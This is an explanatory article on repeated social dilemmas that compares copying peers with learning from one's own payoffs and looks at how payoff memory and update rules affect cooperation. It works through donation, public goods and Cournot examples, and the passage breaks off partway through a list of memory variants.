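# Learning from peers and learning alone in repeated social dilemmas: how memory and strategy change affect cooperation

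## What is a repeated social dilemma, and what can its players remember?

In a social dilemma, each person gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does. Paying taxes and cleaning a shared kitchen are familiar examples. In a repeated social dilemma, the same people face this choice many times, so each can respond to what the others did earlier. Biologists, economists and computer scientists study these dilemmas as small mathematical games because they can then calculate exactly what each way of behaving earns.

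Players can also change how they behave. They may copy someone who is doing better (social learning) or consider only what their own choices earn (individual learning). Whether a group ends up cooperating can depend on which kind of learning its members use and how much they remember.

### A single round

The simplest version is the donation game. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner a larger benefit b. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player earns:

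| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

In either column, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, because the defector avoids the cost and neither choice changes what the partner gives in that round. So two self-interested players both defect and get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

The donation game is a type of prisoner's dilemma. In every prisoner's dilemma, a player earns the most by defecting against a cooperator, less from mutual cooperation, less still from mutual defection, and the least by cooperating with a defector. *Our very first model*, a textbook chapter on simulating populations of players, gives a version with money. Two people have $1000 each, and each can keep it or send it to the other, who receives double. Two keepers finish with $1000 each and two senders with $2000 each,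 but a keeper paired with a sender finishes with $3000. This is a donation game with a benefit of $2000 and a cost of $1000.

### Why repetition helps

In a repeated social dilemma, the same pair plays another round with probability δ, the continuation probability, so a game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Modellers end the game by chance so that the players don't know which round is the last. If they knew, neither would have anything to lose by defecting in it. Expecting this, they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

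Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat: cooperate in the first round, then repeat whatever the other player did last. Someone who always cooperates with this partner earns b − c in every round, or (b − c)/(1 − δ) over the whole game on average. Someone who always defects earns b once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is therefore better when

(b − c)/(1 − δ) > b, which simplifies to δ > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third. At δ = 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average, and cooperating earns 20 while defecting earns 3. At δ = 0.2, most games end after one round, and defecting earns more than cooperating, 3 compared with 2.5. A player who defects just once and then cooperates again faces the same threshold, because the player gains 1 now and loses 3 in the next round if there is one.

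Nobody gains by defecting against tit-for-tat when the game is long enough, but this does not mean that anyone will play tit-for-tat. Against a partner who always defects, the best reply is to always defect, however long the game lasts. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, point out that a long repeated prisoner's dilemma has many equilibria, ranging from mutual defection to full cooperation. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. To find out which equilibrium a group reaches, one has to specify how its members change their strategies.

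### What a strategy can respond to

A strategy for a repeated game is a rule for what to do after each possible history. Since histories grow without limit, modellers usually restrict how many past rounds the rule can depend on.

Reactive strategies depend only on the partner's last move. Two numbers describe one: p, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. Always defect is (0, 0) and tit-for-tat is (1, 0). Generous tit-for-tat is (1, q) with q above zero, so a generous player lets some defections pass. (A full description also needs a first move, but in a long game with occasional mistakes the first move soon stops mattering.)

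Memory-one strategies depend on both players' moves in the last round. There are four possible outcomes of a round, so a memory-one strategy needs four probabilities:

| Probability of cooperating after a round in which… | both cooperated | only the partner defected | only the player defected | both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
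| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Win-stay, lose-shift is the only strategy in the table that a reactive player could not follow. A player using it repeats their last move after a good payoff (here 2 or 3) and switches after a bad one (0 or −1). If the partner cooperated, a player who also cooperated will therefore cooperate again, while a player who defected will defect again. Since the partner's move is the same in both cases, the player has to remember their own move to know what to do next.

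That extra information helps players recover from a mistake. Suppose two win-stay, lose-shift players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The defector earns 3, so it defects again. The other player earns −1, so it switches to defection. Both then earn 0, so both switch back to cooperation. After the same mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another mistake breaks the pattern.

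A memory-n strategy sets a probability of cooperating for each possible history of both players' moves in the last n rounds. This takes 4ⁿ probabilities, which is 16 for n = 2 and 64 for n = 3. Even if every probability must be 0 or 1, the number of strategies grows very fast. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, counts 16 such strategies with one round of memory and 65,536 with two. Many of these are hard to interpret, so Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, study players who track only the partner's last n moves, which takes 2ⁿ probabilities. With n = 2, this still includes familiar strategies such as tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after the partner defects twice in a row.

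Tit-for-tat became famous in the 1980s, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs for a prisoner's dilemma tournament. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat won against 13 other entries, and then won a second tournament with 63. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used the surviving code to rerun the second tournament 25,000 times, and tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns. But many entrants had known the first result and written programs that cooperated well with tit-for-tat, which helped it win. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. In a field of 272 strategies, the best of Axelrod's original entries was a more elaborate relative of tit-for-tat, which came 16th.

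### How often two reactive players cooperate

For reactive players it is possible to work out the long-run result with two lines of algebra. Let x₁ and x₂ be the fractions of rounds in which players 1 and 2 cooperate, once the game has gone on long enough for the first move not to matter. Player 2 cooperates in a fraction x₂ of rounds, and player 1 answers those with cooperation at rate p₁ and the remaining rounds at rate q₁. So x₁ = p₁x₂ + q₁(1 − x₂). Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, call the difference r = p − q a player's degree of reciprocity: how much the player's cooperation depends on the partner's last move. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for always defect. In these terms,

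x₁ = q₁ + r₁x₂ and x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁.

Substituting one equation into the other gives

x₁ = (q₁ + r₁q₂)/(1 − r₁r₂) and x₂ = (q₂ + r₂q₁)/(1 − r₁r₂).

Player 1 then earns bx₂ − cx₁ per round on average, and player 2 earns bx₁ − cx₂.

If player 1 uses (0.9, 0.3) and player 2 uses (0.8, 0.2), both have r = 0.6, so the denominator is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Player 1 cooperates in 0.42/0.64, or about 0.66, of rounds and player 2 in 0.38/0.64, or about 0.59. With b = 3 and c = 1, player 1 earns 1.125 per round, while player 2, who cooperates slightly less, earns 1.375. Both earn well below the 2 per round that each would get if both always cooperated.

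The same formula shows how fragile strict reciprocity is. Two perfect tit-for-tat players have r₁r₂ = 1, so the denominator is zero and the equations have no unique solution, because the outcome depends on the first move. If both players have a 1% chance of error, so that each plays (0.99, 0.01), they cooperate in exactly half of all rounds, and the same is true for any error rate above zero. If they are more forgiving and play (0.99, 0.3), cooperation rises to about 97%.

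### Playing and changing strategy run at different speeds

The calculation above held both strategies fixed, as most models in this field do during a game. These models have two time scales. On the short one, players keep their strategies fixed while they play rounds and collect payoffs. On the long one, players occasionally replace or adjust a strategy based on those payoffs, following an update rule, the formula that determines when and how a strategy changes. For instance, McAvoy and colleagues set the continuation probability at 0.9999, so a pair plays 10,000 rounds on average before either player makes one small adjustment. Learning from a long-run average payoff makes sense only if strategies stay fixed long enough to produce it.

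A simulation can easily match a player's new strategy with the payoff that the old one earned. The chapter *Our very first model* describes a natural way of writing the program that causes this error, in which players revise one after another. The first player to revise switches strategy but keeps the old payoff. The next player may find that payoff attractive and copy the new strategy, which has not yet earned anything. Having all revising players choose their strategies before any of them switches prevents the error.

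Some models do not separate the time scale of play from that of strategy change. Many players who learn by trial and error adjust their strategies after each round, so a partner's behaviour changes while the player is still learning how to respond.

### Three things that go by the name of memory

Because there are two time scales, "a player with a short memory" can mean quite different things.

In game theory, memory usually means the number of past rounds a strategy responds to when choosing a move. Tit-for-tat needs one round of memory, and always defect needs none.

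Payoff memory is the number of past payoffs a player considers when deciding whether to change strategy. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, noticed an odd mismatch in standard models, where players can recall only the last round when choosing a move but know everyone's exact average payoff over all rounds and partners when choosing whom to copy. They compare this standard case with players who consider only one payoff, from the last round of their last game. Player 1 above averages 1.125, but each round gives 2, 3, 0 or −1, so a player who recalls only one round may badly misjudge how well the strategy is doing.

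Then there is the experience that a reinforcement learner accumulates. Reinforcement learning is trial and error made precise: the player keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. In Q-learning, a common form of it that Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) describe in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, the player updates the estimate Q for the action just taken like this:

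new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (payoff just received + γ × best estimate for the next situation).

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly new results replace old ones in the player's estimates, while γ sets how much the player cares about the future. After ten updates, about 35% of the original estimate remains with α = 0.1, compared with 0.1% with α = 0.5. A low learning rate therefore means a long memory, but the player stores only a blend of past results, without a record of individual rounds or payoffs.

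A player can have a long memory in one of these senses and a short one in another. A Q-learner that looks only at the last round before choosing a move has one round of memory in play, but the estimates it uses to choose may combine information from thousands of rounds. A finding that "more memory helps cooperation" is therefore hard to use without knowing which kind of memory the modeller lengthened.

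### Copying others or going by one's own payoffs

Social learning means changing strategy by copying another player, usually one who earns more. Individual learning means changing strategy based on one's own payoffs, either experienced or calculated. *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration* (Hou, She and colleagues, 2025) models learning from experienced payoffs, by trial and error. The pair from the worked example shows why the difference might matter. Player 1 earns 1.125 and sees player 2 earning 1.375. If player 1 copies player 2, both play (0.8, 0.2), cooperation falls to one half, and both earn 1, less than either earned before. Suppose player 1 instead ignores player 2's payoff and tries being slightly more cooperative, with (0.95, 0.35). Each extra unit of cooperation costs player 1 1 but raises player 2's cooperation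 by 0.6 units, each worth 3 to player 1. Player 1's payoff therefore rises to about 1.19, so individual learning favours more cooperation here. This need not hold in other settings. Within any single pair, the more cooperative player earns less, so copying the higher earner means copying the less cooperative player. In a larger population, players who reciprocate can earn more than defectors by meeting each other, and copying then spreads cooperation. And a player who learns from their own payoffs against someone who always defects will learn to defect.

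## How does copying a peer differ from judging one's own alternatives?

In the last example, whether player 1 gained or lost depended only on the update rule, and modellers can choose from many such rules. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, survey more than half a century of research on learning in these games. They note that researchers who each studied only a few parameters often got apparently contradictory results. To compare findings, we need to know exactly what the players do and what information they use.

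### Three ways to copy

The Moran process comes from genetics, where it describes births and deaths in a population of fixed size. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, explain how it works for games. Each step goes like this:

1. Convert every player's payoff π into a fitness, f = 1 − w + wπ. The number w lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the game matters.
2. Choose a role model, giving each player a chance in proportion to their fitness.
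3. Choose any player at random. This player takes over the role model's strategy.

In the biological reading, the role model has a child, which replaces someone who dies. In the cultural reading, the player in step 3 copies the role model and must accept its strategy, even if the role model earns less than the player. Fitness has to stay positive, so when payoffs can be negative, modellers keep w small or use f = e^(wπ) instead.

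Pairwise comparison gives the player a choice. Two players are enough for a step: one who may change strategy and one role model, both chosen at random. The first copies the second with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(role model's payoff − own payoff))).

This formula is the Fermi function, which *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) took from physics. The selection strength β determines how strongly the payoffs influence the choice. At β = 0, the player copies half the time whatever the payoffs are. If the role model earns 1 more, the probability of copying is 73% at β = 1 and 99.995% at β = 10. At low β, players quite often copy someone who earns less. At very high β, only the order of the payoffs matters, so players are as likely to copy someone who earns slightly more as someone who earns much more.

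Copying the best is the simplest of the three. A player looks at everyone in view, themselves included, and adopts the strategy of whoever earns the most, again regardless of the size of the lead.

All three rules require players to share their strategies and payoffs, which is often unrealistic, as Zheng and colleagues point out. Repeated games make this harder, because an observer sees only moves and has to guess the strategy behind them. For example, a player who always cooperates and one who plays tit-for-tat make the same moves when they play each other.

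Copying also cannot bring back a strategy that nobody uses any more. If everyone defects, there is no cooperator to copy. Modellers therefore usually add mutation, also called exploration, where players occasionally choose a strategy at random.

### Two ways to learn alone

Couto, Giaimo and Hilbe (2022), in *Introspection dynamics*, describe a rule for players who may differ from each other. A rich player's strategy might be useless to a poor one, so copying whoever earns more can be a bad idea. An introspective player does the following instead:

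1. Pick one of their own alternative strategies at random.
2. Work out what it would have earned if everyone else had kept their strategies.
3. Switch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(alternative payoff − present payoff))).

The last step uses the same Fermi function as pairwise comparison, so an introspective player and a copier can be equally sensitive to payoffs and differ only in what they compare with their own payoff. The copier uses what another player earns now, while the introspective player uses what they would have earned with a different strategy.

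Introspective players can ignore other people's payoffs, but they need to understand the game. In a one-round game, they must know what the others did. In a repeated game, they need to know much more, because a different strategy might have changed how the partner behaved. In *Evolutionary hypergame dynamics* (2025), for example, players evaluate a new strategy against the partner's current strategy. In the worked example, player 1 would have to know that player 2 uses (0.8, 0.2), or have some other way to find out how player 2 would respond. Some models go further and have each player calculate which small change would raise their payoff fastest.

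Aspiration dynamics demands far less. Each player has a target payoff A and switches strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(β(present payoff − A))).

A player who earns more than their target payoff usually keeps their strategy, and one who earns less usually switches. This is win-stay, lose-shift applied to whole strategies instead of single moves. The player needs to know only their own payoff and target, and switches without knowing whether the alternative is better. Trial-and-error learners, such as Q-learners, find out by trying it.

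### A game where copying and introspection disagree

Suppose four players in a public goods game each decide whether to put 1 into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by 5, and all four players share it equally, including those who gave nothing. Each contribution of 1 returns 1.25 to every player, so contributing raises the contributor's own payoff by 0.25, whatever the others do.

If two players contribute 1 each, the pool grows to 10 and all four players receive 2.50. After subtracting their contribution, the two contributors earn 1.50, while the other two earn 2.50. Non-contributors always earn 1 more than contributors in the same group, because everyone receives the same share but only contributors pay 1.

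A contributor who copies a higher earner will therefore stop contributing. But the pool then grows only to 5, everyone receives 1.25, and the copier's earnings fall from 1.50 to 1.25. If the others follow, all four end up with nothing, when they could have had 4 each.

An introspective contributor compares the 1.50 they earn now with the 1.25 they would get by stopping, and continues. An introspective non-contributor compares their current 2.50 with the 2.75 they would get by contributing, and starts. With a multiplier of 5, this game isn't a social dilemma, because contributing benefits both the individual and the group, but copiers still end up defecting.

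With a multiplier of 3, the game is a true dilemma because each contribution returns only 0.75 to the person who made it. If two players contribute, they earn 0.50 each and the other two earn 1.50 each. A contributor who stops gets 0.75 instead of 0.50, and a non-contributor who starts gets 1.25 instead of 1.50. Copying and introspection now both lead to defection, although all four players would earn 2 each if they all contributed.

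With two actions and four players, it is easy to calculate how often players contribute in the long run. The table assumes that one player revises at a time and that 10% of revisions are random choices between contributing and not contributing.

| Share of players who contribute in the long run | Multiplier 5 | Multiplier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Moran process (w = 0.5) | 31% | 24% |
| Pairwise comparison (β = 10) | 5% | 5% |
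| Copying the best | 5% | 5% |
| Introspection (β = 10) | 88% | 12% |
| Aspiration (β = 10, target 2) | 51% | 47% |

The multiplier makes no difference to players who compare payoffs in pairs. Everyone receives the same share of the pool, so the share cancels out when one player subtracts their own payoff from another's. Under the Moran process, a larger pool helps cooperation a little, because the cost of contributing becomes a smaller part of each player's total fitness.

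For introspection, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, derive an exact formula. With the numbers used here and a multiplier m, each player contributes with probability

0.9/(1 + e^(10(1 − m/4))) + 0.05.

This passes one half exactly when m passes 4, the number of players. The other players' choices don't appear in the formula, because the gain from contributing is the same however many others contribute. In the long run, each of the four players contributes with this probability, independently of the others. Foster and colleagues show that the same thing happens in a single round of the donation game, where only the cost c matters. The benefit b drops out because an introspective player choosing between plain cooperation and plain defection can't affect whether they receive it.

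Under aspiration, contribution rates differ little between the two games. Because dissatisfied non-contributors start contributing and dissatisfied contributors stop, many of the switches cancel out. The result also depends on the target payoff. If it is too high for anyone to reach, everyone keeps switching and about half contribute.

### Reciprocity within a pair and across a population

In repeated games, who earns more can depend on whom the copier looks at. In the earlier donation game, with b = 3, c = 1 and ten rounds on average, two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each. When a defector plays against tit-for-tat, the defector earns 3 and the tit-for-tat player earns −1. Two defectors earn nothing.

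A tit-for-tat player never earns more than their partner within a pair. They defect only in response to a defection, so they never defect more often than their partner. Each extra defection puts a player b + c ahead of their partner, and a tit-for-tat player is always either level or one defection behind. In a population of two, where one plays tit-for-tat and the other always defects, a copier can therefore learn only to defect.

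Suppose that 100 people each play everyone else once, and that ten use tit-for-tat while the other 90 always defect. Each tit-for-tat player earns 20 from each of the nine others and loses 1 to each of the 90 defectors, for a total of 90. Each defector earns 3 from each of the ten tit-for-tat players and nothing from the other 89 defectors, for a total of 30. A tit-for-tat player still never outscores a partner within a match, but earns three times as much as a defector overall, so anyone who copies a higher earner will copy tit-for-tat. In a population of this size, tit-for-tat players each earn more than defectors once there are at least seven of them.

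An introspective defector would reach nearly the same conclusion. If at least six of the other 99 players use tit-for-tat, switching to it raises the defector's own payoff. The two thresholds are close because one person among 100 has little effect on what anyone else earns, so a defector who switched would earn about as much as tit-for-tat players earn now.

In the population of two, a peer's payoff is a poor guide to what a player would earn by switching. The defector earns 3 and would earn 20 by switching to tit-for-tat, but cannot infer this from the partner's payoff of −1. An introspective defector makes the switch, and both players then cooperate. If the tit-for-tat player revises first, however, they switch to always defect, because 0 is better than −1, and then neither player gains by changing alone. Introspection can therefore lead this pair to cooperation or defection, depending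 on who revises first, while copying higher earners leads only to defection.

### The spite effect

Economists found the same problem in markets. In a Cournot market, several firms make the same product and each decides how much to produce. The more they produce in total, the lower the price.

Suppose two firms make the same product, each unit costs 1 to make, and the price is 13 minus total output. If both firms make 4 units, the price is 5 and each earns 16. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output, so this is an equilibrium, called the Cournot outcome. If one firm then makes 5 units, the price drops to 4. Its own profit falls to 15 and the other firm's falls to 12, so the firm that expanded earns less than before but looks more successful than its rival.

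If the rival copies it, both make 5 units and earn 10 each. One of them may then try 6 units and earn 6 while the other earns 5. If the other copies again, neither makes a profit. The copying stops here because the price has fallen to the cost of a unit, and any firm that expands further loses more than its rival. Economists call this the competitive, or Walrasian, outcome. It benefits customers, but the firms could have earned 18 each by making only 3 units each.

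Biologists call behaviour that harms both the individual and others spite. Such behaviour can spread in a small population if it harms the others more, because success in competition depends on doing better than one's rivals. This is the spite effect, and it requires no ill will. The player who stopped contributing in the four-player game also produced it, losing 0.25 while reducing each of the others' payoffs by 1.25.

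Vriend (2000), in *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, demonstrated the effect with two versions of a genetic algorithm, a search method that starts with a set of candidate rules, keeps those with high scores more often, and makes new ones by combining and randomly altering them. In the social version, each firm had one production rule and a single algorithm worked on the rules of all firms, so a rule survived by earning more than other firms' rules. In the individual version, each firm had its own set of rules and its own algorithm, so a rule competed only with that firm's other rules. The social learners converged on the competitive outcome and the individual learners on the Cournot outcome.

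In this market, learning alone stopped the firms from driving each other's profits to zero, but it did not get them to cooperate. In the two-firm example, cooperation would mean making 3 units each, but a firm that judges its own alternatives will abandon this because it can earn more by making 4 or 5.

Critics soon questioned how general the result was, attributing it to the particular algorithm and the firms' costs. Vallee and Yildizoglu (2007), in *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning*, found that the part about social learning holds up well. Under quite general assumptions about costs and demand, imitation spreads higher output among firms at the Cournot outcome, and firms that copy have no reason to leave the competitive outcome.

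Whether individual learning leads to the Cournot outcome depends on what a firm thinks would happen if it changed its output. In one of Vallee and Yildizoglu's models, firms evaluate their untried rules using last period's price, as if their own output did not affect it. At a price of 5, such a firm expects to earn 4 on every extra unit, so it expands. These firms reach the competitive outcome even though they learn entirely alone. A firm must account for its own effect on the price to settle on the Cournot outcome. Riechmann (2006), in *Cournot or Walras?*, likewise attributes the difference between social and individual learning to how rational the learners are, since learning the Cournot strategy requires a lot of information.

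Vallee and Yildizoglu quote the economist Carlos Alós-Ferrer, who argues that remembering past profits can protect the Cournot outcome. The firm that expanded to 5 units earns more than its rival, 15 compared with 12, but if it remembers earning 16 before expanding, it can see that it made a mistake. With this payoff memory, the firm doesn't have to calculate anything about its rival.

*Coevolutionary Genetic Algorithms for Establishing Nash Equilibrium in Symmetric Cournot Games* (2009) found the opposite pattern in its simulations, where social learners often played the Cournot equilibrium and individual learners never reached it. Evidently, knowing whether an algorithm is "social" or "individual" is not enough to predict what it will do. One also needs to know which payoffs the learners compare and whether they correctly calculate what an alternative would earn.

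### A ceiling on cooperation by copying

In *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026), Foster, Knight and Krapohl prove that under a copying rule that meets the conditions below, the average share of cooperators in the long run is at most one half. The result holds for any number of players who choose between cooperating and defecting, provided that every defector earns more than every cooperator whenever both are present. The players may differ in their contributions and payoffs.

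The update rule has to satisfy these conditions:

- The chance of switching depends only on what players earn now, and not on what anyone would earn after a change.
- Higher payoffs for players who use an action make others more likely to adopt it, and higher payoffs for everyone else never do.
- The rule has no built-in preference for either action, and random exploration is equally likely to produce each of them.
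- If everyone earns the same, the amount they earn doesn't matter, and starting with more cooperators never leads to fewer of them later on.

The last condition, which concerns probabilities, means that one can run two populations with the same random draws and the one that starts with extra cooperators will never have fewer cooperators than the other. Foster and colleagues prove that the Moran process and pairwise comparison satisfy all these conditions.

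The proof compares the real population with an imaginary one in which everyone always earns the same. Swapping the labels "cooperation" and "defection" changes nothing in the imaginary population, so each action's long-run average share is exactly one half. In the real population, defectors earn more than cooperators, so each switch to cooperation is at most as likely as in the imaginary population, and each switch to defection is at least as likely. If both populations start in the same state and their random draws are matched, the real one never has more cooperators than the imaginary one. Its long-run average share of cooperators therefore can't exceed one half.

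Players tossing coins would achieve one half, so copying does no better than chance in any game of this kind, and it can do much worse, as the 5% in the table shows. The theorem covers even the four-player game with a multiplier of 5, where everyone would gain by contributing.

Foster and colleagues also calculated the long-run result for 28,000 combinations of parameters under each of the two copying rules, in public goods games with two to eight players. Cooperation never exceeded one half under either rule. Under both introspection and aspiration, it exceeded one half in 90% of the cases where the multiplier was larger than the number of players, and in none where it was smaller. Simulations with up to 100 players showed the same pattern, although cooperation under aspiration then exceeded one half only slightly.

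Introspection and aspiration raised cooperation above one half only when the multiplier was so large that contributors got back more than they put in, so the game was no longer a social dilemma. With smaller multipliers, cooperation stayed below one half, as it did with copying. In one calculation with eight players, Foster and colleagues found that replacing some Moran players with introspective ones reduced cooperation when the game was a true dilemma. The theorem shows that copiers can miss an opportunity that is good for everyone, but it gives no reason to expect introspective players to cooperate when defecting earns them more.

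The theorem also does not cover most of the repeated game. One can apply it by treating tit-for-tat and always defect as the two actions. In the population of two, the defector always earns more, so copying keeps the share of tit-for-tat players at or below one half on average. In the population of 100, tit-for-tat players earn more than defectors once there are seven of them, so the theorem's condition fails and it no longer limits how common they can become. Foster and colleagues leave open whether a similar limit exists for games with more than two actions, and players who can choose any reactive or memory-one strategy have infinitely many options. Even where the theorem applies, it limits how many players use a strategy, not how often they cooperate. A tit-for-tat player cooperates about once in a game against a defector and in every round against another tit-for-tat player.

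## How does reciprocity spread by copying, and how much must copiers know about payoffs?

When players can choose any reactive strategy, a population that learns by copying rarely settles on one for good. Defectors give way to players close to tit-for-tat, who become more and more forgiving until they forgive too much and defectors return. The population's average level of cooperation depends on how long it spends at each stage, which depends partly on what copiers know about each other's payoffs.

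Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found most of this sequence in computer simulations in 1992. They started with 99 randomly chosen reactive strategies and added one close to tit-for-tat, (0.99, 0.01). All 100 were equally common at first, and each then became more or less common according to its payoff. Early on, the strategy closest to always defect seemed to be winning because it could exploit many unconditional cooperators. Once those cooperators were gone, the strategy close to tit-for-tat spread. Much later, a more generous strategy, close to (1, 1/3), replaced it.

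The simulation stopped there because no new strategies could appear. Lorens Imhof and Nowak later developed a process that keeps introducing them. As *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* describes it, each new strategy can come from anywhere in the range. The probability that it replaces the current strategy is the probability that a single player using it would take over a finite population. Strategies can then become too generous, and the cycle starts again.

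### One turn of the cycle

Suppose 100 players copy each other by pairwise comparison, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, and everyone defects. As calculated earlier, tit-for-tat players earn more than defectors only once there are seven of them. Tit-for-tat can spread from a single player to seven only by luck, when players happen to copy someone who earns less than they do.

Generous players find it much harder than strict reciprocators to spread among defectors. A player who uses (1, 0.3) and opens with cooperation will cooperate with a defector in 37% of rounds, and such players do better than defectors only once there are 31 of them. Strict reciprocators therefore usually have to replace the defectors before generous players can spread.

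Once everyone reciprocates, generosity doesn't lower a player's payoff. Players who use (1, q) always cooperate with each other, whatever their q, so they all earn 2 per round. A copier who compares two of them sees no difference in payoff and copies half the time. More forgiving strategies can therefore spread by chance alone, which biologists call neutral drift. Mistakes give players a reason to forgive, because strict tit-for-tat players who sometimes err cooperate in only half of all rounds.

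The players can't notice that they have become too generous, because nobody is defecting. When a defector appears among very forgiving players, it earns more than they do, others copy it, and the population returns to its starting state.

### How much generosity is safe?

To find the limit, suppose that one player in a large population always defects, and everyone else plays (1, q) and cooperates in the first round. The cooperators almost always meet each other, so they earn b − c per round.

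The defector's partner cooperates in the first round and then with probability q in each later round. A game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so first rounds make up a share 1 − δ of all rounds. The defector therefore receives b in a share 1 − δ + δq of rounds and earns b(1 − δ + δq) on average. Copiers who compare average payoffs favour the cooperators if

b − c > b(1 − δ + δq), which simplifies to q < 1 − c/(δb).

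With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.63. It rises as cooperation becomes more valuable, because cooperators then earn more, which can offset a larger gain to the defector from their forgiveness. When q = 0, the condition becomes δ > c/b, the threshold for tit-for-tat from the first section.

Suppose copiers compare only each player's payoff from the last round of their last game. A cooperator's payoff in that round is almost certainly b − c. The defector's is b if their partner cooperated and 0 otherwise. The last round is also the first with probability 1 − δ, so the partner cooperated in it with probability 1 − δ + δq, the same expression as before.

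If selection is very strong, only the order of the payoffs matters. The defector looks better than the cooperators after receiving b and worse after receiving 0. Defection is therefore more likely to disappear than to spread if the defector receives b less than half the time:

1 − δ + δq < 1/2, which simplifies to q < 1 − 1/(2δ).

With δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.44. The limit does not depend on the benefit or cost, because b is always more than b − c, which is always more than 0. It never exceeds one half, and it is above zero only if games last more than two rounds on average.

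The two limits give different predictions for a population that plays (1, 0.5). With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, a defector in this population receives 3 in 55% of rounds and averages 1.65, less than the 2 that cooperators earn. Copiers who know the averages will usually not copy the defector, but those who see only the last payoff will see the defector earn 3 against a cooperator's 2 in 55% of comparisons.

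If b is less than 2c, cooperators can safely be more generous when copiers see only the last payoff than when they see average payoffs. With b = 1.5, c = 1 and very long games, the limit on generosity is one half for the last payoff and one third for average payoffs. The limit is higher for the last payoff because copiers who respond only to which payoff is larger give the same weight to a defector's lead of 1 after a lucky round as to its deficit of 0.5 after an unlucky one.

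### How much cooperation evolves

These limits show which cooperative populations can resist a defector, but not how often a population will cooperate. In their study of payoff memory, Glynatsi and colleagues simulated the whole cycle with 100 players. They set δ at 0.999, so a game lasted 1,000 rounds on average, and used a selection strength of 1. Each simulation ran for ten million steps, and each step went like this:

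1. Everyone uses the same strategy, except for one player who tries a random reactive strategy.
2. The program calculates the probability that copying will spread the new strategy to all 100 players.
3. With this probability, everyone adopts the new strategy. Otherwise it disappears.

The probability in step 2 is

1/(1 + R₁ + R₁R₂ + … + R₁R₂⋯R₉₉),

where Rₖ compares two chances when k players use the new strategy: the chance that their number falls by one, divided by the chance that it rises by one. If both strategies earn the same, every Rₖ is 1 and the new strategy takes over with a probability of 1%. This is how quickly generosity can drift when nobody defects. When copiers compare average payoffs, Rₖ is e^(−β(new strategy's payoff − old strategy's payoff)), so even a small advantage, repeated at each stage, greatly improves a new strategy's chances.

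Knowing average payoffs led to more cooperation at both of the benefit-to-cost ratios they tried:

| Average cooperation rate | b/c = 3 | b/c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Copiers compare average payoffs | 52% | 98% |
| Copiers compare the last payoff | 37% | 51% |

Even with perfect knowledge of payoffs, players cooperated only about half the time when the benefit of cooperation (b) was three times its cost (c). Knowing average payoffs helped much more when cooperation was very valuable. In further simulations, cooperation among copiers who saw only the last payoff stayed at around 50% once the benefit was at least five times the cost. This fits the formula for their limit, which doesn't contain b or c.

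Most of the cooperative strategies that evolved had q below the calculated limit, which was 1 − c/b with average payoffs and one half with the last payoff. Since δ was almost 1, it hardly affected these limits. The limit of one half is only approximate because it assumes very strong selection. At the selection strength of 1 used here, players are less likely to copy a defector after a lucky round than the formula assumes.

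To see where the difference in cooperation came from, Glynatsi and colleagues started 1,000 simulations with a population of defectors, at b/c = 10, and counted how many new strategies appeared before one took over. This took an average of 159 new strategies when copiers compared average payoffs and 798 when they compared only the last payoff. Populations that started with generous tit-for-tat, at q = 1/3, instead lasted longer when copiers compared average payoffs. A short payoff memory therefore prolongs defection and shortens the periods of cooperation.

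An example may help explain why defectors last so long. Suppose ten of the 100 players use tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, with b = 10, c = 1 and very long games. One in eleven of a tit-for-tat player's partners also plays tit-for-tat. The player earns 9 per round with these partners and almost nothing with the others, which averages about 0.8 per round. Defectors earn almost nothing. At a selection strength of 1, a defector who compares average payoffs copies a tit-for-tat player 69% of the time.

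A defector who sees only the last payoff sees 9 in one case out of eleven and 0 in the other ten. The defector nearly always copies after seeing 9 and copies half the time after seeing 0, so the overall chance of copying is 55%. In the ten cases where the payoff is 0, the comparison does not show that tit-for-tat is doing better.

### Why two payoffs are nearly enough

Glynatsi and colleagues also tried four kinds of copiers who remember more than one payoff. They compared:

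- the last round with each of two partners
- the last two rounds with one partner
- the last two rounds with each of two partners
- the average over a whole game with one partner.

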